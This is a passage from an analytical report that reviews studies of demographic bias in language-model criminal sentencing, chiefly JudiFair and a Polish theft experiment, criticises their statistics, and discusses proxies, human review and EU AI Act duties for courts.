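| Victim from an ethnic minority rather than Han | 8 | 0 | +2% to +8% |
| Defendant from an ethnic minority rather than Han | 2 | 6 | −13% to +4% |
| Defendant with no savings rather than a million yuan | 1 | 8 | −12% to +8% |
| Victim with no savings rather than a million yuan | 2 | 6 | −8% to +7% |
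| Judge with no savings rather than a million yuan | 6 | 3 | −40% to +12% |
| Non-binary judge rather than male judge | 0 | 7 | −16% to −2% |
| Muslim judge rather than atheist judge | 3 | 2 | −10% to +9% |

These counts are incomplete because the published lists of coefficients omit Nova Lite and LFM 40B, and cover only 17 of the 33 biased attributes for Gemini Flash 1.5 8B and 18 of the 24 for Nova Micro. The lists also leave out coefficients that were not significant for every model, so the table shows the direction of the significant effects, not the average effect across all models.

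Court level had the most consistent effect, with all 11 models changing sentences in the same direction. If the models were independent and equally likely to move in either direction, the chance of this would be about one in a thousand. They are not fully independent, since some are closely related and all received the same cases, but the agreement is still hard to dismiss. Pretrial restrictions, including detention, also lengthened sentences in nearly every model that responded to them. Both details can indicate a more serious case, so these effects are not clear evidence of prejudice.

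Wealth affected more models than most other attributes did. Hu and colleagues found that the defendant's savings had a significant effect in 10 of 13 models, while the victim's age had one in a single model. The published coefficients cover nine of the ten models, and the missing one is probably Nova Micro. Eight of the nine gave shorter sentences to defendants with no savings.

Most models that responded to the victim's savings also gave shorter sentences when the victim had none. These models seem to treat crimes against poor people as less serious, rather than showing leniency to the poor. Perhaps mentioning a million yuan makes any crime sound more serious, whoever has the money. That would fit the results for the defendant and the victim, but not for the judge, since six models gave longer sentences when the judge had no savings.

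Six of eight models gave shorter sentences to ethnic minority defendants, and all eight models that responded to the victim's ethnicity gave longer sentences when the victim belonged to a minority. Both effects were significant in five models. If ethnicity caused these effects, and not the wording of the inserted text, those five models favour minorities both as defendants and as victims.

Effects of the judge's characteristics are the hardest to excuse, because nothing about the judge changes what the defendant did. In all seven models where having a non-binary judge made a difference, sentences were shorter than under a male judge. The effects of the judge's religion and savings differed in direction between models. LFM 7B gave 40% shorter sentences under a judge without savings, but this result is an outlier, with a coefficient more than twice the size of any other that Hu and colleagues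 list.

Hu and colleagues conclude that attributes of the courtroom and procedure cause slightly more bias than those of the defendant, victim and crime. Across the 15 models, 40% of the courtroom and procedure attributes were biased, compared with 39% of the others. They found a much larger difference between demographic attributes, such as gender and religion, and non-demographic ones.

### Do the models favour women?

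The positive coefficient for Gemini Flash 1.5 is not the only one that contradicts the claim in Hu and colleagues' text that models generally treat women more leniently. Nine models have a significant coefficient for female defendants, and six of the nine are positive, which means longer sentences for women:

| Model | Women compared with men | Ethnic minority defendants compared with Han |
|---|---|---|
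| Gemini Flash 1.5 | +11% | −12% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | +11% | −10% |
| Mistral NeMo | +8% | −13% |
| DeepSeek R1 32B | +7% | −13% |
| GLM 4 Flash | +6% | −9% |
| Gemini Flash 1.5 8B | +4% | −6% |
| GLM 4 | −3% | +2% |
| Phi 4 | −3% | not significant |
| Qwen2.5 72B | −4% | not significant |

The row for Qwen2.5 72B has no attribute label, but it is the model's first row, where the defendant's gender usually appears. The positive effects are also larger on average. Gemini Flash 1.5 gives a woman about 40 months in a case where it gives a man 36.

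The claim in the text would not hold even with the missing results. The published lists omit the coefficients for the defendant's gender in Nova Lite, Nova Micro and LFM 40B, where it might have a significant effect. Even if all three favoured women, six models would favour women and six would favour men.

Alternatively, someone may have swapped the male and female labels before running the regressions. Six of the nine models would then favour women, as the text says. A separate table comparing the models' errors across groups does not rule this out. It has the same signs for eight of the nine models, but it uses the same case variants, so an early mistake would affect both tables.

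The results for ethnicity make a problem in the data more plausible. The six models that gave women longer sentences are also the only six that gave minority defendants shorter ones, and the two effects are often similar in size. A formatting difference that the male and minority variants happened to share could produce this pattern, but it is hard to think of a social prejudice that would.

Swapped gender labels, combined with contradictions in the case files, could also explain the results. The contradictions are probably most common in the female and minority variants. If they shorten sentences, both groups should appear to receive leniency, and the results would show this if the gender labels were reversed. Distinguishing between a labelling error, a formatting problem and a real difference in how the models treat women and minorities requires checking the underlying variants. Hu and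 colleagues have published their data and code, so another team could investigate by rerunning a single model.

The ICLR abstract does not mention the direction of the gender effect, so it neither repeats nor corrects the claim.

Hu and colleagues use this claim as an example of a broader conclusion, that the models' biases tend to mirror those of human courts. For gender, they cite research by McCoy and Gray on how jurors decided a child sexual abuse case. Their other example is household registration, which records where a Chinese citizen officially lives. They write that this attribute also tends to increase the models' sentences, and they cite research by Jiang and Kuang on harsher sentences for rural migrants.

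The coefficients do not support that example either. The defendant's household registration significantly affected the sentences given by four models. GLM 4 and Phi 4 gave sentences about 1% longer to defendants registered in another province, while Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral Small 3 gave sentences about 2% shorter. The inserted sentence also does not indicate whether the defendant comes from a rural area. Neither example is good evidence that the models learned biases from court records, though they may have learned some.

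### Sexual orientation

*Is Artificial Intelligence Fair for All?* (ICML 2026) tested the defendant's sexual orientation in more detail. It varied the offence, prompt and jurisdiction across six models and obtained 3,236 valid outputs. Heterosexual defendants received longer sentences on average than LGBTQ defendants. The gap appeared mainly in scenarios where the defendant's orientation was prominent, although no explanation mentioned it.

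JudiFair's results lean the other way. Its list contains eight significant coefficients for the defendant's orientation, spread over six models:

| Model | Homosexual compared with heterosexual | Bisexual compared with heterosexual |
|---|---|---|
| Phi 4 | +4% | +4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +4% | +5% |
| Gemini Flash 1.5 | +1% | not significant |
| GLM 4 Flash | not significant | +2% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | not significant | −1% |
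| DeepSeek R1 32B | −3% | not significant |

Both studies may be right about the models and cases they used. JudiFair adds a sentence about the defendant's sexual orientation to judgments for many kinds of crime, and in most of them orientation is irrelevant to what happened. If a model responds mainly when orientation is part of the story, the average effect across all those judgments will be small. The studies also group defendants differently. JudiFair estimates separate effects for homosexual and bisexual defendants, whereas the other study compares heterosexual defendants with LGBTQ defendants as a whole.

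### A shop theft in Poland

Struniawski and colleagues found no significant gender difference. They tested two older models, LLaMA 2 with 70 billion parameters and Mixtral 8x7B, on their invented Polish theft case. Each model received 600 files, and LLaMA returned a usable answer for 565 and Mixtral for 560.

| Model | Average for men | Average for women | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 70B | 5.67 months | 5.53 months | 0.27 |
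| Mixtral 8x7B | 7.51 months | 6.78 months | 0.31 |

The differences in suspended sentences and in how often the defendant received no penalty were not significant either. The abstract nevertheless reports significant disparities, "particularly in how female defendants with children are treated". The results contain no separate test for women with children, and the conclusion says that both models avoided explicit gender bias.

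But the results are weak evidence that the models treat men and women equally. Mixtral's average sentence was almost 10% shorter for women than for men, a larger gap than many of the statistically significant gaps in JudiFair. Struniawski and colleagues used the Mann–Whitney test, which ranks all the sentences and checks whether one group tends to rank higher. The test treats the files for men and women as unrelated, so it can miss differences that JudiFair's within-case comparison could detect.

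In one answer, the model wrote a few lines of code instead of a judgment, setting the sentence at six months if the defendant was female and eight months otherwise. This answer is more revealing than the averages, although a single answer cannot show how often gender mattered. The researchers discarded it because it was in the wrong format, so the difference did not appear in their results.

The number of children had a small effect in LLaMA. Its average sentence rose from 5.28 months for defendants without children to 5.90 months for those with five, and the difference between family sizes was significant (p = 0.007). Struniawski and colleagues would expect the opposite from a court, since judges often treat parenthood as a reason for leniency. Mixtral's average fell by more, from 7.90 to 6.14 months, but its sentences varied so much that the change was not significant (p = 0.12). The median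 sentence was six months for every family size in both models.

The results for the value of the stolen item are unreliable. For LLaMA, the averages, the correlation of 0.159 and the p-values are the same as those for the number of children. Two different experiments would almost never match so closely, so someone probably reported the same analysis twice.

Mixtral's figures have a different problem. The researchers used ten prices, but the reported p-value of 0.409 is what their test would give for six groups, which is the number of family sizes. With ten groups, the same test statistic would give about 0.83. Neither p-value is significant, but the mismatch makes it unclear which groups the test compared. We therefore cannot tell from the study whether either model gives longer sentences for more expensive goods.

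### Guilt, character and reoffending

In a related experiment, *LLMs as Simulated Jurors* had models act as jurors and judge guilt instead of choosing a sentence. It found a bias against White defendants. The experiment crossed four attributes, three with two values and one with three, to make 24 versions of the case. It collected 2,304 responses, an average of 96 per version.

Earlier research on human jurors was part of its motivation. In sexual assault trials, for example, the defendant's race, the parties' social status, the number of allegations and the delay before reporting can influence a verdict independently of the evidence. But bias in verdicts can differ from bias in sentences, and the two could even disadvantage different groups. A hypothetical model might convict 60% of White defendants and 50% of Black defendants, then give those it convicts average sentences of 20 and 24 months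 respectively. A study of verdicts would find a bias against White defendants, while a study of sentences would find one against Black defendants. If acquitted defendants were counted as receiving zero months, the average would be 12 months for both groups.

Liu studied two other influences on judgment. The virtuous victim effect is the tendency to see people as more moral because someone has wronged them. The halo effect of a prestigious job may make a defendant seem better in unrelated ways. Liu describes the work as the first systematic study of these effects in language models.

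The models showed an elevated virtuous victim effect, and Liu concludes that this and the refusals, especially from Claude Sonnet 4, limit the models' immediate use in helping judges. Some of the answers the experiment compares are sentences, and others are ratings of a person's character. A higher rating for a victim could lead to a longer sentence for the defendant, but the rating alone does not show that it does.

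Pan and colleagues' experiment with COMPAS descriptions is less directly related to sentencing because it tests only predictions of reoffending. A racial gap in those predictions is a reason to test sentencing, but it can't replace that test.

### Why the results disagree

Changing only the model can reverse a result. JudiFair uses the same cases, instructions, wording and reference category for every model, yet Qwen2.5 7B gives women sentences 11% longer than men's, while Qwen2.5 72B gives them sentences 4% shorter. GLM 4 and GLM 4 Flash also give conflicting results for gender. Related models from the same developer can differ in this way, so there is little reason to expect a Polish study of LLaMA and Mixtral to match a Chinese study of other models.

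The results may also depend on the cases. Struniawski and colleagues used one simple theft, for which the typical answer was six months. If a model tends to answer in round numbers such as six, a slight bias toward one group may never change the answer. JudiFair's judgments cover many offences and a much wider range of sentences, so a small bias has more chances to change the answer in a close case. Legal systems may also treat the same fact differently, and a model may have been trained on far more legal text from one country than from another.

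Part of the disagreement could come from how prominent the attribute is. The Polish indictment lists gender among the defendant's personal details, next to education and income. JudiFair states it in a separate sentence, which a model may treat as especially important.

Statistical choices affect what counts as a finding. Hu and colleagues accept p-values below 0.1, while Struniawski and colleagues use 0.05. Under the stricter threshold, the reduction for homosexual defendants in DeepSeek R1 32B (p = 0.087) would not be significant. Comparing only significant results can make two studies seem to disagree when they found similar effects, or hide a disagreement when one study was too small to detect an effect.

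Applying these results to current systems is therefore risky. The newest model in JudiFair dates from January 2025, and both models in the Polish study are older than any in JudiFair. A court considering a model released in late 2026 could not predict from these audits even whether the model would favour men or women, and would need to test it on the kinds of cases the court hears.

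## What the method cannot show about fairness in court

An audit like JudiFair measures whether a model's sentence changes when one statement in the case file changes. A court needs to know whether defendants will receive fair sentences, and a model could sentence defendants unfairly even if its coefficient for every attribute were exactly zero.

### Unfairness that leaves the coefficient at zero

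A model that gives every defendant twice the sentence a court would give has a coefficient of zero for all 65 attributes and an inconsistency rate of zero.

A model can also disadvantage a group through a *proxy*, a fact that is more common in that group than in others. Suppose a model adds three months when the defendant has no fixed address, and 60% of minority defendants and 20% of Han defendants have none. Minority defendants then get sentences 1.2 months longer on average (three months times the 40-point difference). An audit that changes only the word for ethnicity does not detect this difference, because both versions of a file give the same information about the defendant's address.

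To find a proxy effect, an auditor has to vary the proxy and then work out how common it is in each group. JudiFair's nearest example is household registration. GLM 4 gives sentences about 1% longer to defendants registered in another province. If half of one ethnic group's defendants were registered in other provinces and only a tenth of another's were, the first group's sentences would be about 0.4% longer for that reason. That is tiny, but the coefficient for ethnicity wouldn't show a larger effect either. Whether a proxy effect is unfair is a legal question. For example, earlier convictions may also be more common in one group than another, but the law generally requires courts to take them into account.

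Offsetting effects are a third way to reach zero. In this invented audit of 1,000 cases, the model is lenient to women in theft cases and harsh to them in drug cases:

| Offence | Cases | Effect of "female" on the log sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Theft | 600 | −0.10 |
| Drugs | 400 | +0.15 |
| All cases | 1,000 | 0.00 |

If 80% of a court's cases were drug cases, a model that had passed the audit would give women sentences about 11% longer on average (an effect of +0.10). Separate regressions for each offence would reveal the problem, but each would have fewer cases and so a larger standard error. Effects can also cancel out between kinds of defendant, as with the interaction between gender and unemployment.

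### Accuracy against the sentence the court gave

Because JudiFair starts from real judgments, Hu and colleagues can compare the model's sentence with the human court's. If the gap between the two is larger for one group than for another, they call this *imbalanced inaccuracy*. They estimate it with the same regression as before but a different outcome:

|S_ij − R_i| = γ_i + Σ_k α_k D_jk + ε_ij,

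where R_i is the court's sentence in case i. There is no logarithm, so α_k is a number of months.

A model can be biased without showing imbalanced inaccuracy, meaning larger errors for one group than another. In the paper's hypothetical example, a model gives men 100 months and women 200, while the court gave both 150. The model is biased by 100 months, but its error is 50 months for each group.

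The models' overall accuracy is poor. At a temperature of zero, the average absolute error across 15 models was about 65 months, ranging from 46 for DeepSeek R1 32B to 111 for LFM 40B. Hu and colleagues conclude from the average percentage error of 219% that the models are generally several times harsher than the courts.

An average error of 219% is not enough to support that conclusion. A sentence that is too short can be wrong by at most 100%, so the average does require some sentences much harsher than the court's, but a few are enough. If a model matched the court exactly in nine cases and gave 23 months in a tenth case where the court had given one month, its average error would be 220%. Hu and colleagues could settle the matter by publishing each model's average or median sentence next to the courts'. Part of any harshness may also come from the sample answer of 180 months in the prompt.

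The gaps between groups are small compared with an average error of 65 months. Gemini Flash 1.5 is wrong by 56 months on average, and its error is 7 months larger for women than for men. Even without the gender gap, the model would be too inaccurate for any court to use in setting a prison term.

### A sentence passed on someone else

The term R_i creates a problem that the bias regression does not have, because the court sentenced only the defendant in the original file. If that defendant was a man, nobody knows what sentence the court would have given a woman in the same case.

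Suppose the court gave a man 36 months and would have given a woman 30 in the same case, and the model also gives 36 and 30. The model has reproduced the court's behaviour, including any bias in it. But the regression compares both variants with the man's actual sentence of 36 months, so the model appears to be six months less accurate for women.

Hu and colleagues connect their measure to "accuracy equity", an idea from earlier work on the COMPAS risk scores. Researchers can check each COMPAS prediction against what that person went on to do. An auditor could similarly compare the model's sentences with the courts' sentences for real men, and then do the same for real women. But the men's and women's files describe different crimes, so this would bring back the confounding that editing the files was meant to remove.

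It is also unclear why the court's sentence should count as correct. A bail model's prediction that a defendant will miss a hearing can be checked against whether the defendant turns up. A prison term has no such outcome, so it can only be checked against the judgment of a particular court.

### How far the measure repeats the bias results

The absolute value makes imbalanced inaccuracy look more independent of bias than it is. In each row of this table, the model gives a man 40 months and a woman 50:

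| Court's sentence | Error for the man | Error for the woman | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 months | 10 | 20 | +10 |
| 45 months | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 60 months | 20 | 10 | −10 |

When the model is too harsh on both defendants, the difference in their errors equals the bias in months, because every extra month for the woman is an extra month of error. When the model is too lenient on both, the difference is the same size but has the opposite sign. If the woman gets 4 months more in every case, and the model is too harsh on both in 75% of cases and too lenient on both in the rest, the coefficient is 0.75 × 4 − 0.25 × 4 = 2 months.

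If over-sentencing dominates, then, the two sets of results should have the same signs, and they do:

| Model | Contrast | Change in the sentence | Change in the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash 1.5 | Female rather than male defendant | +11% | +7.4 months |
| Phi 4 | Female rather than male defendant | −3% | −1.3 months |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Minority rather than Han defendant | −10% | −10.3 months |
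| GLM 4 Flash | Defendant with no savings rather than a million yuan | −11% | −7.3 months |
| GLM 4 | Higher rather than primary court | +7% | +3.9 months |
| LFM 7B | Judge with no savings rather than a million yuan | −40% | −17.7 months |

Excluding Mistral Small 3, well over a hundred contrasts appear for the same model in both of Hu and colleagues' lists, and each has the same sign in both.

 

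These lists contain only significant results, so the full set of results may agree less closely. But we would expect this pattern if the models mostly give longer sentences than the courts.

The measure can produce odd results. The row for LFM 7B shows the model as nearly 18 months more accurate when the judge has no savings, probably because its sentences are usually too long and mentioning a judge without savings shortens them.

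Mistral Small 3 has to be left out because its error coefficients are identical to its bias coefficients, down to the p-values. If these coefficients were in months, a defendant's lack of savings would change the error by about a day and a half. Someone probably pasted the bias results into the error table. The list in that table covers 19 attributes, the same number as in the bias analysis, while the summary gives 18 for imbalanced inaccuracy.

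Hu and colleagues find significant imbalanced inaccuracy in 14 of the 15 models, and report that models with more biased attributes also tend to have more attributes with unbalanced errors (p = 0.018). Neither result is very surprising if both measures mostly reflect the same differences in sentences. The exception is DeepSeek R1 32B, which has 22 biased attributes but only nine with unbalanced errors, and the lowest percentage error. Perhaps it is too lenient about as often as it is too harsh, so the differences cancel, though its erratic answers could also hide them.

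### Are more accurate models more biased?

Hu and colleagues also report that bias increases "substantially" as accuracy improves, and suggest that models acquire bias as they are trained to predict real judgments. If that were right, a court would have to choose between a more accurate model and a less biased one.

Across 15 models, the correlation between a model's average error in months and its number of biased attributes is −0.70, which is significant (p = 0.004). But LFM 40B has by far the largest error and the fewest biased attributes, and without it the correlation is −0.42 (p ≈ 0.14). Phi 4 has the most biased attributes and the second-smallest error, and leaving it out as well weakens the correlation to −0.18. The most accurate model, DeepSeek R1 32B, has fewer biased attributes than average.

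LFM 40B's erratic answers explain its position on the graph more simply than a trade-off does, because they differ from the court's sentence and also make any bias hard to detect. Other models may still show a trade-off, but these 15 provide little evidence of one.

### From one prompt to a decision in court

In a real trial, the prosecution and the defence argue about the sentence, which doesn't happen in JudiFair's single prompt. A defence lawyer might point out that the proposed term is far above the usual range, which could reduce a bias that the audit found. Wealthier defendants might also have better lawyers, which would add an inequality that the audit leaves out.

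The war-crimes appeal in *Judge AI*, by Eric Posner and Shivam Saran, comes closer to a real proceeding because the decision-maker received briefs from both sides, a statute, a precedent and the trial judgment. The defendant had supported an army that committed war crimes, and the legal question was whether a conviction required him to have directed his help specifically towards those crimes. In one version he regretted the violence and worked for reconciliation after the war, and in the other he showed no remorse and ridiculed the tribunal.

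In the versions where precedent supported the conviction, GPT-4o and the federal judges decided as follows:

| Defendant | GPT-4o upheld the conviction | Judges upheld the conviction |
|---|---|---|
| Sympathetic | 100% | 40% |
| Unsympathetic | 96% | 100% |

GPT-4o's figures come from 25 runs of each version, while the judges' figures come from only a handful of judges per version. None of the judges mentioned sympathy in their written reasons.

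The experiment can't show whether GPT-4o was fairer than the human judges, because there is no agreed correct answer to compare the decisions with. Posner and Saran argue against concluding that it was, partly because 91 law students, like GPT-4o, followed precedent and ignored sympathy, and few people would prefer students to experienced judges. They argue that the law is incomplete, and that judges sometimes do well to depart from a rule that would produce a bad result. But a judge who departs from the rules to help a likeable defendant may also do so to the disadvantage of an unlikeable one.

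The dispute matters because audits treat any response to an extralegal attribute as a fault. This is easy to defend when the attribute is the judge's religion, but harder when it is a sympathetic portrayal of the defendant, which in a sentencing case often includes remorse, a lawful reason for leniency. Remorse does not have that role in an appeal against conviction, so a result about such an appeal may not carry over to sentencing.

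Whether the defendant's portrayal affected GPT-4o's decisions also depended on the role it was given. When Posner and Saran asked it to assess the trial court's decision as a legal scholar, the portrayal had a significant effect (p = 0.012). An auditor who had tried only the first prompt would have reported no effect. Posner and Saran describe the change as bringing GPT-4o closer to the judges, but they also report that it agreed more often with the conviction when the defendant was sympathetic, the reverse of what the judges did.

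Posner and Saran then ran 14 more tests, mostly with newer models. Sympathy had an effect in four of the eight tests that gave the model every document in full, though in one of those four the effect was reversed. It had no effect in the six tests that used summaries of the longest documents. They suggest that summarising removed the subtle signs of sympathy. However, those signs appeared only in the briefs and the agreed facts, which GPT-4o had received word for word. Differences between the models, or the length of the full documents, seem more likely explanations.

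### When a judge has the last word

Courts that use language models generally leave the decision to a judge. *Algorithmic and Economic Perspectives on Fairness* (2019) points out that a fair recommendation does not guarantee a fair decision unless the judge always follows it. It cites research on risk scores in Virginia, where only some judges appeared to use them in sentencing.

Suppose a model recommends 12 months for every defendant in a certain kind of case, and judges would otherwise give 15. If they follow the recommendation for 80% of Han defendants and 50% of minority defendants, the average sentences are 12.6 and 13.5 months. The model's recommendations are the same for both groups, and so were the judges' sentences before they had the model, but minority defendants now get sentences almost a month longer on average. *Rethinking Algorithmic Fairness for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023)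 studies this problem with sentencing data by regressing judges' compliance on the defendant's race and the algorithm's recommendation.

A biased tool may still improve matters if the people it advises were more biased without it. Research on bail has had mixed results. Posner and Saran describe a study by Kleinberg and colleagues in which a predictive model could have cut jailing by 41.9% with no increase in crime. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judicial decisions, describes another study in which the recommendations of a tool called the PSA were wrong more often than the decisions of judges working alone, and were needlessly harsh on cash bail. A court needs a comparison of decisions made with and without the tool, which an audit of the model alone cannot supply.

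Public confidence is a poor substitute for that comparison. *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in which 7,651 participants evaluated sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions. Participants considered a decision by an algorithm less fair than one by a human. This gap disappeared when a human reviewed the algorithm's recommendation and kept the final say, even if the review was minimal. Human review closed the gap completely among White and conservative participants but only partly among Black liberals.

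Chen and colleagues warn of "human-washing", where nominal human oversight makes a flawed process look legitimate. Their experiments measure how fair people think a procedure is, not whether its sentences are fair. A judge who approves every recommendation in a few seconds might satisfy most of the public while passing on all of the model's bias.

### What a court or regulator could ask for

The European Union's AI Act classes an AI system as high-risk if its purpose is to help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a particular case. Purely administrative aids, such as software that anonymises judgments, are not in this category. Providers of high-risk systems must examine their data for bias and document the system's accuracy. They must also design the system so that people can oversee it effectively, taking into account the risk that they rely on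 it too much. The Act does not prescribe an audit like JudiFair or set a maximum gap between groups.

The Act originally set these duties to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 December 2027 at the latest, so a court or supplier needs to check which date is in force. The classification depends on a system's intended purpose, so a judge's private use of a general chatbot is harder to classify than a product sold to courts.

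A court that commissions an audit can ask for more than a count of biased attributes. It should see the results for each type of offence, weighted by its own mix of cases, because opposite effects can cancel out when offences are combined. It should also see how the model's average sentences compare with its own and with the legal range, because comparing variants of a case cannot show whether the model is harsh in general. To check for proxies, the court could list facts that differ between local groups, such as having no fixed address, and have the auditor vary those as well.

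The audit should use the prompt, documents and settings that the court will use. If judges will see the model's reasoning, the model should produce reasoning during the test.

The court could test how recommendations affect judges' sentences by randomly choosing which cases come with one. This needs far more data than an audit, because each defendant receives only one sentence. Suppose 10,000 cases are split equally into four groups, men and women with and without a recommendation, and log sentences within each group have a standard deviation of 0.6. The standard error of the change in the gender gap is then 0.024, so a change of 5% would be only about two standard errors from zero. The estimate would be less precise if fewer of the defendants were women.

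An easier first step is for the court to record each recommendation, the judge's final sentence and the time between them. These records would show whether judges depart from the model's recommendations more often for some groups, and whether they review them at all. The court should also require a new audit whenever the supplier changes the model, since even closely related models can be biased in opposite directions.
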